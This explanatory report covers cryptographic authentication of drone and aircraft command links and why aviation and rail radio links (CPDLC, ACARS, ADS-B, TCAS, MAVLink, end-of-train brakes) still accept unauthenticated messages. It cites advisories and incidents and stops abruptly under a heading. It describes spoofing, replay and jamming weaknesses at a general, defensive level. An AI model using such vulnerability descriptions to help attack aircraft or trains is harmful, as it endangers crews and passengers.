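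These ICAO standards apply from 26 November 2026, and CAAF's *SD ATELCOM VOL VI* (2025), which copies them into Fiji's rules, gives the same date. The matching operating rules may come later. Eugenio Diotalevi, who represents air traffic controllers on ICAO's drone panel, reported in April 2026 that ICAO's technical commission had recommended postponing them to November 2030 (*Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, 2026).

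Regulators mostly set the goal and leave the method open. ICAO names no algorithm or key length, and its chapters on particular satellite and ground links contain only the words "to be developed". The proposed US rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, Part 108, sets cybersecurity goals without prescribing how to meet them, according to *Hacker No Fly Zone*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell. Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the FAA sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026. The current US industry standard, RTCA's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards for C2 Link Systems* (2023), is 1,058 pages long. It expands the scenarios for air taxis and package delivery, according to Unmanned Airspace's *uAvionix implements RTCA DO-377 communication standard for low altitude UAS operations*.

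The cryptography is well established. In *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025) describe a complete design that they built for the Portuguese Army and tested with portable computers in place of the ground stations and the vehicle. A similar design could protect a single command, such as an order for a cargo drone to climb to 3,000 feet.

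### Agreeing on a key before departure

The station and the drone first need a key, a secret number that nobody else has. They can agree on one while an eavesdropper listens, using a method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. A version with tiny numbers works like this:

1. Both sides publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23.
2. The station secretly picks 3, computes 5³ = 125, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10.
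3. The drone secretly picks 7, computes 5⁷ = 78,125 and sends the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 17.
4. The station raises the drone's 17 to the power 3, and the drone raises the station's 10 to the power 7. Both get the remainder 14, which is their shared secret.

The eavesdropper has only 10 and 17. When the numbers are as large as those used in practice, no ordinary computer can calculate the secret from them in a useful time. Rebolo and colleagues use a variant based on elliptic curves, which gives the same protection with shorter numbers.

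This exchange does not reveal who is at the other end. An impostor between the two could agree on one key with the station and another with the drone, then alter any message that passes between them. Digital signatures prevent this. Each side signs its messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key, which cannot be used to make them.

The drone must also verify that a public key belongs to its ground station. It uses a certificate, which lists a name and a public key and carries the signature of a certificate authority. The drone stores the authority's public key before the mission. In the Portuguese design, each side checks the signature on the other's certificate, its validity dates, whether the authority has revoked it, and whether the name and network address match. The two sides derive two session keys, one for each direction, only after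 these checks succeed.

Public-key calculations are slow, but Driscoll and colleagues point out that this hardly matters if they take place during pre-flight preparation. In flight, the two sides use the shared session keys, which allow much faster checks.

### The tag on each command

The station now attaches a tag to its climb command. The tag is a message authentication code, a short string computed from the message and the shared key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approves three general-purpose kinds, HMAC, KMAC and CMAC (*Message Authentication Codes*). The Portuguese design uses HMAC, but CMAC, specified in NIST's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2005), is easier to describe. When CMAC uses the standard AES cipher, the sender splits the message into 128-bit blocks and encrypts the first. The sender then combines the result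 with the second block, encrypts again, and continues to the end, mixing in another secret value before the last encryption. The tag is the first bits of the final result.

An authentication tag is computed with a secret key, so an attacker without the key has to guess the tag. A checksum also reveals altered messages, but it needs no key, so an attacker who changes the command can compute a new checksum to match.

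When the command arrives, the drone makes these checks:

1. It computes the tag from the message and its own copy of the key, and discards the message if the two tags differ.
2. It checks that the message's counter is higher than the last one it accepted.
3. It compares the message's timestamp with its own clock and rejects anything too old.
4. It checks that this sender has permission to give this type of command.

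The second and third checks are there because a tag stays valid when somebody copies it. An attacker could record the climb command and replay it an hour later, when another aircraft is overhead. If the drone has already accepted command number 4,071, it rejects a copy with that number. The attacker cannot renumber the copy without invalidating the tag, which also covers the counter.

A counter alone does not stop an attacker who blocks a command and delivers a recording of it a minute later, because the drone has not yet seen that number. With a timestamp, the drone can reject the command as too old. Rebolo and colleagues reject duplicates and any message outside a 400-millisecond window. This window suits Wi-Fi, where they measured one-way delays of about 8 milliseconds, but leaves little room on their tactical radio, where messages took about 400 milliseconds. Timestamps also require synchronized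 clocks, and many vehicles set theirs by satellite navigation signals, which an attacker can spoof.

Dworkin warns that in some protocols an attacker can also send a device's own tagged message back to it. A drone can block this by using one key to send and another to receive, so that its own messages fail the check.

The station and the drone hold the same key, so either could have produced a given tag, and the tag cannot prove which of them did. That might matter to an accident investigator. A signature could show which of them sent the command, but an elliptic-curve signature is usually 64 bytes long, four times the length of the Portuguese tag.

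### Secrecy and authentication are separate

None of this hides the command, so anybody listening can read "climb to 3,000 feet" unless the station also encrypts it. Encryption alone does not prevent changes. Many methods combine each bit of a message with one bit of a secret stream, so flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit after decryption. An attacker who knows which bit controls the landing gear could change "down" to "up" without being able to read the rest.

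Driscoll and colleagues describe an incident that shows the separate uses of authentication and secrecy. An Air France captain flying home from Japan made an urgency call to report that half the cockpit electronics had failed. Somebody, apparently in North Korea, then posed as air traffic control and tried six times to direct the aircraft into danger. Authentication would have let the crew recognise the instructions as false. The captain suggested that keeping the urgency call secret might have prevented the attack, presumably because the attacker would not have known that the crew was struggling.

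### How long must a tag be?

Suppose an attacker sends the drone 100 guesses a second for an hour, or 360,000 in all. A 32-bit tag has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so the chance that one of the guesses succeeds is about 8 in 100,000. A 64-bit tag has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, which cuts the chance to about 2 in 100 trillion.

The 32-bit tag misses the one-in-a-billion hourly target by a factor of about 84,000, while the 64-bit tag beats it by a factor of about 50,000. Dworkin gives a general formula for the number of bits *t*, where *N* is the number of wrong guesses the system allows before it retires the key and *p* is the acceptable risk:

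*t* ≥ log₂(*N* / *p*)

With *N* = 360,000 and *p* = 10⁻⁹, the tag must be at least 49 bits long. By the same formula, a 32-bit tag is enough if the receiver retires the key after four wrong guesses, but then anybody could disable the link by sending four junk messages. NIST (2025) has proposed a minimum tag length of 32 bits for CMAC, with at least 64 recommended in general.

These figures assume an attack in every hour of flight. If an attack came only once in 100,000 hours, even the 32-bit tag would meet the target, but nobody can measure that rate. The harm from one lucky guess also depends on the command. In a stream of 20 control positions a second, a false position lasts only a twentieth of a second, whereas a false order to shut down an engine does its damage if it is accepted once.

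Longer tags use more of the link's capacity. The table assumes a control message with 12 bytes of command and 4 bytes of counter. It also assumes a link that carries 5,000 bits per second, roughly the rate Rebolo and colleagues measured on their tactical radio.

| Tag | Chance of a correct guess in an hour | Message length | Commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No guess needed | 128 bits | 39 |
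| 32 bits | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 160 bits | 31 |
| 64 bits | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 192 bits | 26 |
| 128 bits | 10⁻³³ | 256 bits | 19 |

A controller that needs 20 commands a second could use the 64-bit tag on this radio but not the 128-bit tag. On Wi-Fi, which carried more than 25 million bits per second in the same tests, the difference between the two tags is negligible.

A key should also be used for only a limited number of messages, because an attacker who finds two messages with the same full-length code may be able to forge a third. Dworkin's default limit for AES is 2⁴⁸ messages per key, enough for hundreds of thousands of years at 20 commands a second. The limit for the older Triple DES cipher is 2²¹ messages, which would be reached in about 29 hours at that rate. NIST has proposed removing Triple DES from the standard.

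### Delay and jitter

A remote pilot adjusts the controls while watching a picture sent back from the aircraft, which shows how it responds. If the picture is a second old, the pilot corrects an error that has already changed and may overcorrect. Driscoll and colleagues put the total delay in some drone operations at up to a couple of seconds, enough to make this kind of control difficult.

Each trip round the loop includes two encryptions and two decryptions, and each of these adds to the delay. A typical cipher must also collect a full 128-bit block before it can process it. In an example from Driscoll and colleagues, 32 bits of starting data and 32 bits of integrity data bring the total to 192 bits, which take 38 milliseconds to arrive at 5,000 bits per second and 0.2 milliseconds at 1 million bits per second.

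Jitter, the variation in delay, is often worse than the delay itself. Engineers can design a controller around a steady lag of 200 milliseconds, but if the lag jumps between 50 and 350 milliseconds, the controller acts on data of unknown age. A receiver can hold early messages to even out the timing, but this makes every message as late as the slowest.

Driscoll and colleagues complain that designers of general-purpose ciphers compete on peak speed, although a control loop depends on worst-case speed. Many ciphers start slowly after a key change and slow down again when other programs push the cipher's data out of the processor's cache. Driscoll designed the BeepBeep cipher in 1999 to avoid both problems.

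In the Portuguese tests, however, cryptography was a small part of the delay. Processing took 1 to 3 milliseconds per message, while a round trip over the tactical radio took 840 to 970 milliseconds. Air taxis may have less time to spare. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) cites a limit as low as 10 milliseconds for safety-critical manoeuvres. Processing at both ends would use over a third of that, but the Portuguese prototype ran Python scripts on ordinary computers, and dedicated equipment should be faster.

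Link delay also affects other traffic. Diotalevi reports that controllers may have to keep remotely piloted aircraft farther apart, particularly near airports, and that ICAO has not yet published performance values for command links.

### Whose keys does the aircraft accept?

Cryptographic authentication depends on the right parties holding the keys. Driscoll and colleagues show that it can be hard to say who those parties are. An avionics supplier makes the cryptographic equipment, and a manufacturer installs it and sells the aircraft to a leasing company, which leases it to an airline. When the airline doesn't need the aircraft, it rents it to a charter company, which hires a crew who normally work for a rival airline. Any of these parties could plausibly supply the keys for a flight. The engine maker may also want its own key, to receive performance data from engines it leases by the hour.

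The usual answer is a public key infrastructure, a system for issuing, distributing and revoking certificates. Driscoll and colleagues object that it handles the logistics but doesn't determine whom to trust, with what, and to do what. An airline might accept the US government holding its keys but worry about which other governments will receive them.

The Portuguese design suggests a partial answer, because it separates identity from permission. A long-lived certificate identifies each machine. A short-lived credential, signed by the mission commander, specifies which station may give which kinds of command to which vehicle, and until when. In civil aviation, a manufacturer or national registry could certify the aircraft's identity, and the charter company could sign a credential for a single flight. But while an army has one commander at the top, civil operators would still have to agree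 whose signature makes a credential valid, and that party would hold much of the final authority over the aircraft.

Encryption laws complicate operating vehicles across borders. Almost every country restricts the import, export or use of encryption in some way, and many require that a government agency be able to read encrypted messages. The easiest way to comply is to hand over the keys. But if the same key also authenticates commands, anyone who obtains it from the agency can forge them. Using separate keys for secrecy and authentication avoids this, because the agency needs only the secrecy key.

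Some legal problems would remain even if commands were sent without secrecy, because somebody still has to deliver the authentication keys secretly. If the keys change at a border, the aircraft must switch keys quickly or pass through a zone where neither side can authenticate the other. Loading the next country's keys before departure would help.

### Revoking a stolen key in flight

If the operator learns during a flight that somebody has stolen a ground station's private key, the certificate authority in the Portuguese design signs a new list of revoked certificates and the commander broadcasts it. Each vehicle and station checks the signature, confirms that the list is newer than its own, passes it on, and ends any session with a machine whose certificate is on the list. The commander can also revoke a single credential, which removes one station's permission without expelling it from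 the network.

The timings imply that a vehicle dropped a revoked station about 30 milliseconds after the commander sent the order over Wi-Fi, and that the delay rose to about 0.6 seconds when part of the route used the tactical radio. These are averages of seven laboratory runs in which nobody tried to stop the message.

Someone who steals a key has an incentive to block the revocation list, since a vehicle that never receives it will keep obeying the stolen key. Credentials that expire soon limit the damage. So does a rule in the Portuguese design that a vehicle must hold an unexpired revocation list before it accepts a new credential. But under that rule, an attacker who blocks updates for long enough can prevent a legitimate replacement station from taking over.

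Routine key renewal may not stop the thief either. The design computes new session keys from the original shared secret and a fresh random number, so anyone who has stolen the secret and sees the number can compute the new keys. Rebolo and colleagues list as future work a stronger protection that would prevent a stolen long-term key from exposing past sessions.

Revoking a station also leaves the aircraft with one fewer station that can control it. A drone over a field can land if it loses its only station, but an aircraft over an ocean may have nowhere to land and only one station in contact. It would need a second station, whose keys are already on board the aircraft, before anyone could safely revoke the first.

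### Aircraft that outlast their cryptography

An airliner delivered in 2026 may still be flying in the 2050s. By then a large quantum computer might be able to reverse the calculations behind Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve signatures, using a method Peter Shor published in 1994. The computer's owner could work out a certificate authority's private key from its public key and issue a valid certificate to a false ground station.

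The tags on individual commands are much less vulnerable to quantum computers. The best known quantum attack on a 256-bit secret key takes about as much work as an ordinary attack on a 128-bit one. A quantum computer also doesn't help with guessing tags over the radio, because the drone still has to receive and check each guess. Key agreement, signatures and certificates are the parts that need replacing.

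NIST published the first quantum-resistant standards for these in August 2024, but the replacements take up far more space. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, the main signature standard, is 2,420 bytes, and its public key is 1,312. A certificate has to contain at least one of each, which would occupy the 5,000-bit-per-second tactical radio for about six seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for the elliptic-curve equivalents. Setting up a session over that radio already took 16 seconds in the Portuguese tests. The added delay could matter a great deal when a new station has to take over in flight, though it matters little before departure.

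The deadline for adopting quantum-resistant cryptography differs for secrecy and authentication. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them decades later with a quantum computer, so long-lived secrets need protection now. A forged command works only if it arrives while the aircraft still accepts the old signatures. Operators therefore have to replace those signatures before a quantum computer can forge them, and start early enough to allow for the years it takes to modify and recertify a fleet. NIST's draft plan of November 2024 would disallow elliptic-curve signatures after 2035.

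Manufacturers can prepare for quantum-resistant signatures by leaving spare memory and message space and making the algorithms replaceable. An aircraft that accepts either the old or the new signature during the changeover is only as safe as the weaker one, since an attacker can choose which to forge. Requiring both signatures avoids this, but every ground station has to upgrade first. The aircraft also needs a quantum-resistant way to check software updates, or an attacker could forge the upgrade.

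### What a valid tag leaves open

Commands from a stolen or hijacked ground station pass every check, because the station holds the right keys. Limiting each station's credentials helps, since a station with permission only to monitor a drone cannot steer it. Equipment between the station and the aircraft can also be compromised, and Ghazanfari and colleagues list compromised gateways among the threats to air-taxi links. If a gateway checks the tag and then passes the command on unprotected, anyone who controls the gateway can change the command, so the aircraft should check the tag itself.

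Checking the transmitter's hardware as well as its certificate could catch some uses of stolen certificates. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Securing UAV Communications by Fusing Cross-Layer Fingerprints*, trained software to recognise individual drones from small manufacturing flaws in their radios and motion sensors. With two impostor drones, the software was right 97.5% of the time. That could support an alarm, but a check that is wrong one time in 40 is a poor basis for accepting flight commands. The method also lets the ground identify a drone, whereas a drone checking a command would need to identify the ground station, which has no motion sensors in flight to compare.

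A genuine command can still be harmful. If an authorised pilot types 300 feet instead of 3,000, the tag will be valid, the counter will be correct and the pilot will be entitled to give the order. Only separate information about the world, such as a terrain map, can show that the aircraft should not carry out the command.

An attacker can jam the link without producing a valid authentication tag. Authentication lets the aircraft reject false commands, but if no genuine ones get through, it must fly without instructions.

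### Losing the link by accident or by design

ICAO defines three states for a command link. In the nominal state, the remote pilot can manage the flight safely. When the link drops out, becomes too slow or loses integrity, the system enters a decision state and starts a timer. If the link does not recover before the timer expires, the system enters the lost-link state. The timer's length depends on the airspace.

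The aircraft then follows a procedure prepared before the flight, such as continuing on its route for a set time, circling, returning to base or landing at an alternative site. Unmanned Airspace notes that RTCA has published guidance on lost links in US airspace, DO-400. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that proposed Part 108 would require operators to ensure good communications coverage with such cases in mind. Collision avoidance stays on, and Diotalevi describes planned guidance to warn military pilots that an aircraft they intercept may dodge them automatically.

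When the signal returns, ICAO requires the remote pilot to take a deliberate action before normal control resumes. This gives the pilot a chance to notice that something is wrong.

An attacker can trigger the lost-link procedure by jamming the link. Air traffic controllers need to know in advance what an aircraft will do without its link, but anyone else who learns the procedure can predict this too. A jammer could drive a drone away from an area it was watching, or send it towards a landing site where somebody is waiting. Ghazanfari and colleagues single out handovers between stations as a target. They recommend using two different links, such as a 5G network and an aviation radio band, spreading signals across many frequencies, and using antennas that focus on the station.

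A shorter timer reduces how long the aircraft can be without effective control, but it also lets a brief burst of interference trigger the procedure. If the timer restarts after every momentary recovery, it may never run out on a link that works only a tenth of the time, so a monitor should also count the total time lost.

The choice is harder for a system meant to defeat a hijacker. If losing the link returned control to the cockpit, a hijacker could take over using only a jammer carried in hand luggage. The stored route in Boeing's patent avoids this, but if the system locked out the crew by mistake, they too would be unable to intervene while the aircraft flew that route.

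## Why do safety-critical radio links still accept unauthenticated messages?

An authentication tag adds a few bytes to a message and a few milliseconds to its processing. Most of the radio links that airliners, small drones and freight trains use every day still lack one and have only checksums, which do not stop a forger.

| Link | What it carries | Who relies on it | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
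| CPDLC | Text instructions from air traffic control, and the crew's replies | Controllers and airline crews | Whether a controller sent the message |
| ACARS | Weather, loading figures, engine data, some clearances | Airlines, crews and controllers | Who sent the message, and whether anyone changed it |
| ADS-B | Each aircraft's identity, position, altitude and speed | Controllers and nearby aircraft | Whether the aircraft exists and is where the message puts it |
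| TCAS II | Queries and replies between aircraft | Crews avoiding a collision | Who sent the query or reply |
| MAVLink | Commands to small drones, and their status reports | Drone operators and autopilots | Who sent the command, unless the operator turns signing on |
| End-of-train link | Brake pressure at the rear, and emergency brake commands | US freight train crews | Whether the train's own locomotive sent the command |

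### Text messages to the cockpit

Controller–pilot data link communications (CPDLC) let an air traffic controller send a text instruction, such as to climb to a new altitude. The crew answers with a standard reply such as WILCO ("will comply"). CPDLC is particularly useful over oceans, where ordinary VHF radio doesn't reach. Many aircraft receive CPDLC messages over the Aircraft Communications Addressing and Reporting System (ACARS), an older data link from 1978 that airlines also use for their own messages.

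The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, examined both in September 2026. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that outsiders could intercept or spoof these text messages because of weaknesses in authentication, encryption and protocol design. It gives two examples of spoofed messages. The first cancels a clearance and disrupts flight operations. A crew at the gate would probably wait and ask why, so the usual result would be a delay. The second could result in an unsafe flight, and a crew that accepts a false altitude or loading figure has no reason to stop and ask.

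GAO worked from FAA documents and interviews and did not report sending forged messages to aircraft. Its finding therefore shows that the authentication check is missing, but not how often an attacker would succeed.

The FAA might not notice a successful attack. *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had completed formal risk assessments for only one of the eight radio-dependent systems GAO reviewed. Tools exist to monitor the airwaves continuously, but FAA officials told GAO that budget constraints were a key reason the agency lacked them, according to *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026). The FAA can therefore investigate an incident only after somebody reports it. A crew that believes a forged message has no reason to report it, so the lack of reported attacks on these links is weaker evidence of their safety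 than it seems.

GAO made nine recommendations on managing radio threats, working with other organisations and securing the text messages, and the Department of Transportation accepted them all on the FAA's behalf. Ryan highlights continuous monitoring for interference, spoofing and jamming, as well as stronger authentication and data protection for ACARS and CPDLC. Senator Ron Wyden called the technology "incredibly insecure" and blamed the FAA for not requiring the industry to use secure communications, according to Claims Journal's *US Aircraft Communications With FAA 'Incredibly Insecure,' Senator Says* (2026).

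### Position reports and collision warnings

Aircraft using ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast) report their positions in a stream of short messages, usually using data from their own satellite navigation receivers. Controllers use these reports alongside or instead of radar, and other aircraft can display them. Andrei Costin and Aurélien Francillon showed in 2012 that inexpensive equipment could produce false ADS-B messages. Controllers can compare a report with radar, or check whether the signal reached several receivers at times that fit the reported position, but a single aircraft has fewer ways to check.

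TCAS II, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system on airliners, queries nearby transponders, uses the reply time to calculate each aircraft's distance, and reads the altitude from the reply. It therefore doesn't depend on the other aircraft's reported position. If a collision threatens, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. Crews must follow this instruction even when a controller tells them the opposite. In 2002 a Russian airliner's crew obeyed a controller and descended while the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the aircraft hit a cargo jet over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

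In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on two weaknesses in TCAS II that European researchers had found:

- **False aircraft.** An attacker could make a nonexistent aircraft appear on the display and possibly trigger an order to climb or descend. CISA rated this 6.1 out of 10 for severity and said that no mitigation was available.
- **Suppressed warnings.** An attacker posing as a ground station could stop the system from giving climb and descend orders. This affects aircraft whose transponders follow an older standard. CISA rated it 8.2, and a newer transponder or a newer collision-avoidance system fixes it.

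The first attack is hard to carry out because the forged reply must arrive within millionths of a second of the right time. CISA said both weaknesses can be exploited in a laboratory but are unlikely to be exploited elsewhere because they require very specific conditions. The severity scores are consistent with this because they mainly measure how bad the consequences would be and what access an attacker needs, not how often anyone will try.

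### Drones and freight trains

MAVLink is a compact protocol for sending commands to small drones and receiving their status. By default, it neither encrypts nor authenticates messages, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues, 2026). ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that uses MAVLink, runs on more than a million vehicles. In earlier tests that the paper reviews, one researcher used real equipment to show that false messages could hijack an ArduPilot drone or deny its operator control, and another team used false messages to disable a mission or force a drone to hover.

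Other drones use their own links, which vary in quality. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) cites a drone whose Wi-Fi encryption had well-known flaws that let researchers insert their own commands. The survey also describes Remote ID, the broadcast of identity and position that the FAA requires from small drones, as "highly unsecured". Future drone traffic services are supposed to rely on it.

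The end-of-train radio link connects the locomotive of a US freight train to a device on the last car, which reports the pressure in the brake pipe. The driver can also order the device to release that pressure, which applies the brakes from the rear. This matters when a blockage in the pipe stops a brake command at the front from reaching the rest of the train. In 1996 a train with such a blockage ran away down Cajon Pass in California, and two crew members died. Federal rules then made the two-way devices widely compulsory.

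Only a checksum protects these brake commands. In July 2025 CISA warned that an attacker could forge them to stop a train suddenly or possibly overwhelm its brakes, and rated the weakness 8.1 out of 10 in severity. A CISA official said an attacker would need access to the railway line, detailed knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment. Neil Smith, one of the two researchers credited with discovering the weakness, considers the attack much easier and cheaper than that.

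Smith says he first reported the problem in 2012. The other researcher, Eric Reuter, found it independently and presented it at a security conference in 2018. The Association of American Railroads announced a replacement in 2025, with installation starting in 2027 at the earliest. The public advisory came 13 years after the first report, and the first replacement equipment will come at least 15 years after it.

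### What attackers have done so far

The best-documented misuse involves ordinary voice radio, which has no authentication either. Besides the British cases of 1999 and the false controller who addressed an Air France captain, at least two people have gone to court for giving pilots false instructions. In 1993 a man known as the "Roanoke Phantom" did so near an airport in Virginia. In October 2016 someone posing as a controller told the crew of a Virgin Australia airliner to abandon their approach to Melbourne. The crew climbed away and landed later, and police charged a 19-year-old man.

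In August 2023, somebody halted more than 20 trains in Poland by broadcasting the railways' emergency stop signal, a radio command that has no authentication. Nobody was hurt. The Polish system differs from the American one, but the incident shows that people will attack an unprotected brake command if they can reach it.

False collision warnings have occurred outside the laboratory without an attacker. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received warnings about aircraft that were not there. Senator Ted Cruz later told a hearing that the Navy and the Secret Service had caused the warnings by testing counter-drone equipment on a frequency that TCAS uses. A deliberate attack would be harder, because it would have to produce a believable aircraft at a chosen moment.

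For the other aviation links, the public evidence comes mostly from laboratories and controlled tests. The real incidents that GAO describes, at Newark, Dallas and Denver, all involved interference with satellite navigation, not forged text messages. As of 2020, GAO had found no reports of a successful cyberattack on an airliner's avionics. False text messages and false collision warnings are therefore best treated as demonstrated weaknesses with no confirmed malicious use against an airline flight.

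### Why the old links survive

**Aircraft must be able to communicate with controllers in every country they fly over.** A flight from Chicago to Delhi, for example, passes through the airspace of many countries. If one country began to reject messages without authentication tags, it would lose contact with most visiting aircraft. If it accepted messages with or without tags, an attacker could leave the tag off. A country gets the full benefit only when nearly everybody has upgraded, so it has little reason to go first.

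**The equipment lasts for decades.** Aviation Today (2020) listed long update cycles and outdated systems on older aircraft among the risks GAO had identified. The FAA was also reluctant to look for weaknesses in aircraft already in service, telling the auditors that testing them could corrupt aircraft systems and endanger safety. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020) recommended that the FAA consider developing safe procedures for independent tests, the only one of six recommendations that the agency rejected. The FAA's worry is reasonable for an aircraft about to carry passengers, but much less convincing for a retired aircraft or avionics on a bench.

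**The messages have little room for authentication data.** A standard ADS-B message is 112 bits long, and only 56 of those bits carry the report, so a 64-bit authentication tag would not fit. Tags are also poorly suited to broadcasts, because any receiver that shared the key could forge messages. A 64-byte digital signature avoids this, but it would fill ten more messages for each one it protected. An aircraft could sign several reports together, though a receiver would then have to wait for the whole batch before it could trust the first report.

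The ADS-B channel is already crowded. Sharifi and colleagues note that small drones are generally not allowed to use it, partly because there would be too many of them for the available spectrum. Drones also have little spare weight and power for security equipment.

Bandwidth is only part of the explanation. MAVLink's optional signature adds only 13 bytes to a message, including a 48-bit tag. An attacker making 100 guesses a second for an hour would have about a 1.3 in a billion chance of forging a message, which is enough protection for most small drones. But an operator has to set up a key and turn signing on, and the drone works without signing.

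**A failed check could block a genuine warning.** This can happen when a certificate expires, a clock drifts or a maintenance crew loads the wrong key. If a check on collision warnings wrongly rejected one genuine warning in 10,000, it would suppress 100 in every million. If a suppressed warning does as much harm as a false one, the check is worth having only if it stops more than 100 forgeries for every million genuine warnings. No forgeries have been confirmed so far, so an engineer who goes by past experience will leave the check out.

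That calculation is weak because the number of forgeries can jump from zero as soon as somebody decides to attack. It also assumes that the equipment must reject any message that fails the check. A cockpit display could instead show the message and mark it as unverified. This would preserve a genuine warning but leave the decision to a crew with perhaps 20 seconds to act. The same problem arises with the end-of-train device, since rejecting a brake command on a runaway train could be fatal.

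**Nobody is responsible for the whole problem.** In the United States, the FAA regulates aircraft and runs air traffic control, while the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regulates security at airlines and airports. *Turbulence Ahead* (2025), from the cybersecurity policy project CSC 2.0, has a section on their overlap. In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported that the two agencies worked together but had key shortfalls to address. According to Cybersecurity Dive, three organisations told its auditors that TSA rules issued in 2023 had confused them because they thought the FAA was their regulator. A 2024 law gave the FAA exclusive power to make cybersecurity rules for civil aircraft.

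That law removes one excuse, but coordination is still uneven. In its September report, GAO judged that the FAA's joint work on cybersecurity fully met two of eight recommended practices and partly met the other six. The FAA also had no procedures for sharing information with companies outside its established groups. Those companies matter because an airline may own the aircraft, an avionics firm its radio and a communications provider the network that carries the messages. Each can reasonably say that its own upgrade is useless unless the others upgrade too.

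### Do crews catch false messages?

The usual defence of accepting unauthenticated messages is that a text message cannot move an aircraft by itself, because someone reads it first. A crew told to descend towards high ground will probably question the instruction, because they know the route and have a terrain display. If they accept it, their WILCO reply goes to a controller who never sent the instruction and can ask what they are doing. Radar will show the unexpected descent, and TCAS provides further protection if another aircraft is in the way. On voice frequencies, other pilots and the real controller may also hear the impostor.

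This argument is good for instructions that are strange or can wait, but weaker for plausible ones, as the Melbourne case shows. Controllers often tell aircraft to abandon an approach, so the crew had little reason to doubt the voice, and they did not catch the false message in time. The harm was limited because climbing away from a runway is normally safe and real controllers could guide the aircraft back.

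The human check also depends on the reply getting through and on someone noticing that it is odd. Many ACARS messages never get this scrutiny. For example, a crew may copy a slightly wrong loading figure into the flight computer without any controller seeing it. Pilots have even less chance to question a TCAS order, because training since Überlingen has taught them to obey within about five seconds, without debate.

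Some systems already act on unauthenticated messages automatically. On the Airbus A380 and some later Airbus models, the autopilot can fly the TCAS manoeuvre itself, although the pilots can disconnect it. The Polish emergency signal automatically braked every suitably equipped train in range. If drivers had had to apply the brakes themselves, some might have hesitated or radioed for confirmation, which would have weakened the attack but also delayed a genuine emergency stop.

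Drones have the least protection of this kind. Konapalli and colleagues traced how ArduPilot turns a command into movement. The software subtracts the measured position from the target position and uses the difference to set a speed, then calculates the acceleration, the tilt of the aircraft and the power for each motor. The inner steps repeat 400 times a second. If somebody inserts a false target, each step still works correctly and the drone flies accurately to the wrong place. Limits on acceleration and tilt keep the flight smooth but do not make the destination safer. A geofence, a boundary that the drone may not cross, does restrict where a false command can send it.

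A takeover system that replaces the crew would keep some of the old protections and lose others. Controllers could still watch the aircraft on radar and query a reply to a message they had not sent. Engineers could program the system to check each instruction against terrain, fuel and the aircraft's performance. They would find it much harder to reproduce the suspicion of a pilot who finds a controller's phrasing odd or knows that the airport never uses that route. An attacker could also study the programmed checks in advance and write a message that passes all of them, which might then work on every aircraft with the same software.

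Software can verify an authentication tag on every message, which a pilot cannot do by eye. Designers could therefore let an automated system use unauthenticated links for information, such as weather and traffic, but accept commands only over an authenticated link. Garmin's Autoland comes close to this, since it takes no routing instructions from controllers.

Separating information from orders does not fully protect an automatic system. A false weather report could lead it to choose a worse runway without giving it any order. Collision warnings are harder to handle, because the system must either act on an unauthenticated reply or risk ignoring a real aircraft. There is no crew to consult, so the designers must make that choice before the flight.

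### How far the replacements have got

ARINC 823, a security standard for ACARS messages, has existed since 2007, but few airlines use it. The longer-term successor for air traffic messages adapts ordinary internet protocols to aviation and lets the aircraft and the ground system authenticate each other. Standards bodies have specified much of it, but in September 2026 GAO found that the FAA still had to develop and carry out a plan to strengthen authentication in the text applications now in use. The Transportation Department's inspector general had also found the agency slow to resolve security risks in its controller–pilot data service, as Carey reported in *FAA slow to resolve DataComm security risks, DOT IG says*.

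The FAA is rebuilding much of its ground equipment and has promised a new air traffic control system by the end of 2028. In March 2026 it surveyed the market for companies that could help modernise the security of the US airspace system, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. New ground stations will not secure the messages unless airlines also fit compatible equipment.

ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS II collision avoidance system, removes the weakness that lets an attacker suppress warnings, but CISA did not offer it as a remedy for false aircraft. Drone operators can turn on MAVLink signing now, and the freight railways have their 2027 target. Authenticated ADS-B is still mostly a research topic, and even a signed report would give a false position if someone had spoofed the aircraft's satellite navigation signals.

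## What can a controller do when its sensors are deceived?

A drone can authenticate every command it receives and still fly to the wrong place. An automatic controller, like the ArduPilot software described earlier, steers by subtracting its measured position from its target. If the measured position is 5 km too far east, the drone arrives 5 km west of its destination. A geofence doesn't help, because the software compares the boundary with the same false position.

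*Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) lists a drone's common sensors as gyroscopes, accelerometers, magnetometers, barometers and GPS. Of these, only GPS directly reports the drone's position on a map. Airliners have more alternatives to GPS, but they also have more equipment that depends on satellite navigation.

### How a receiver calculates its position

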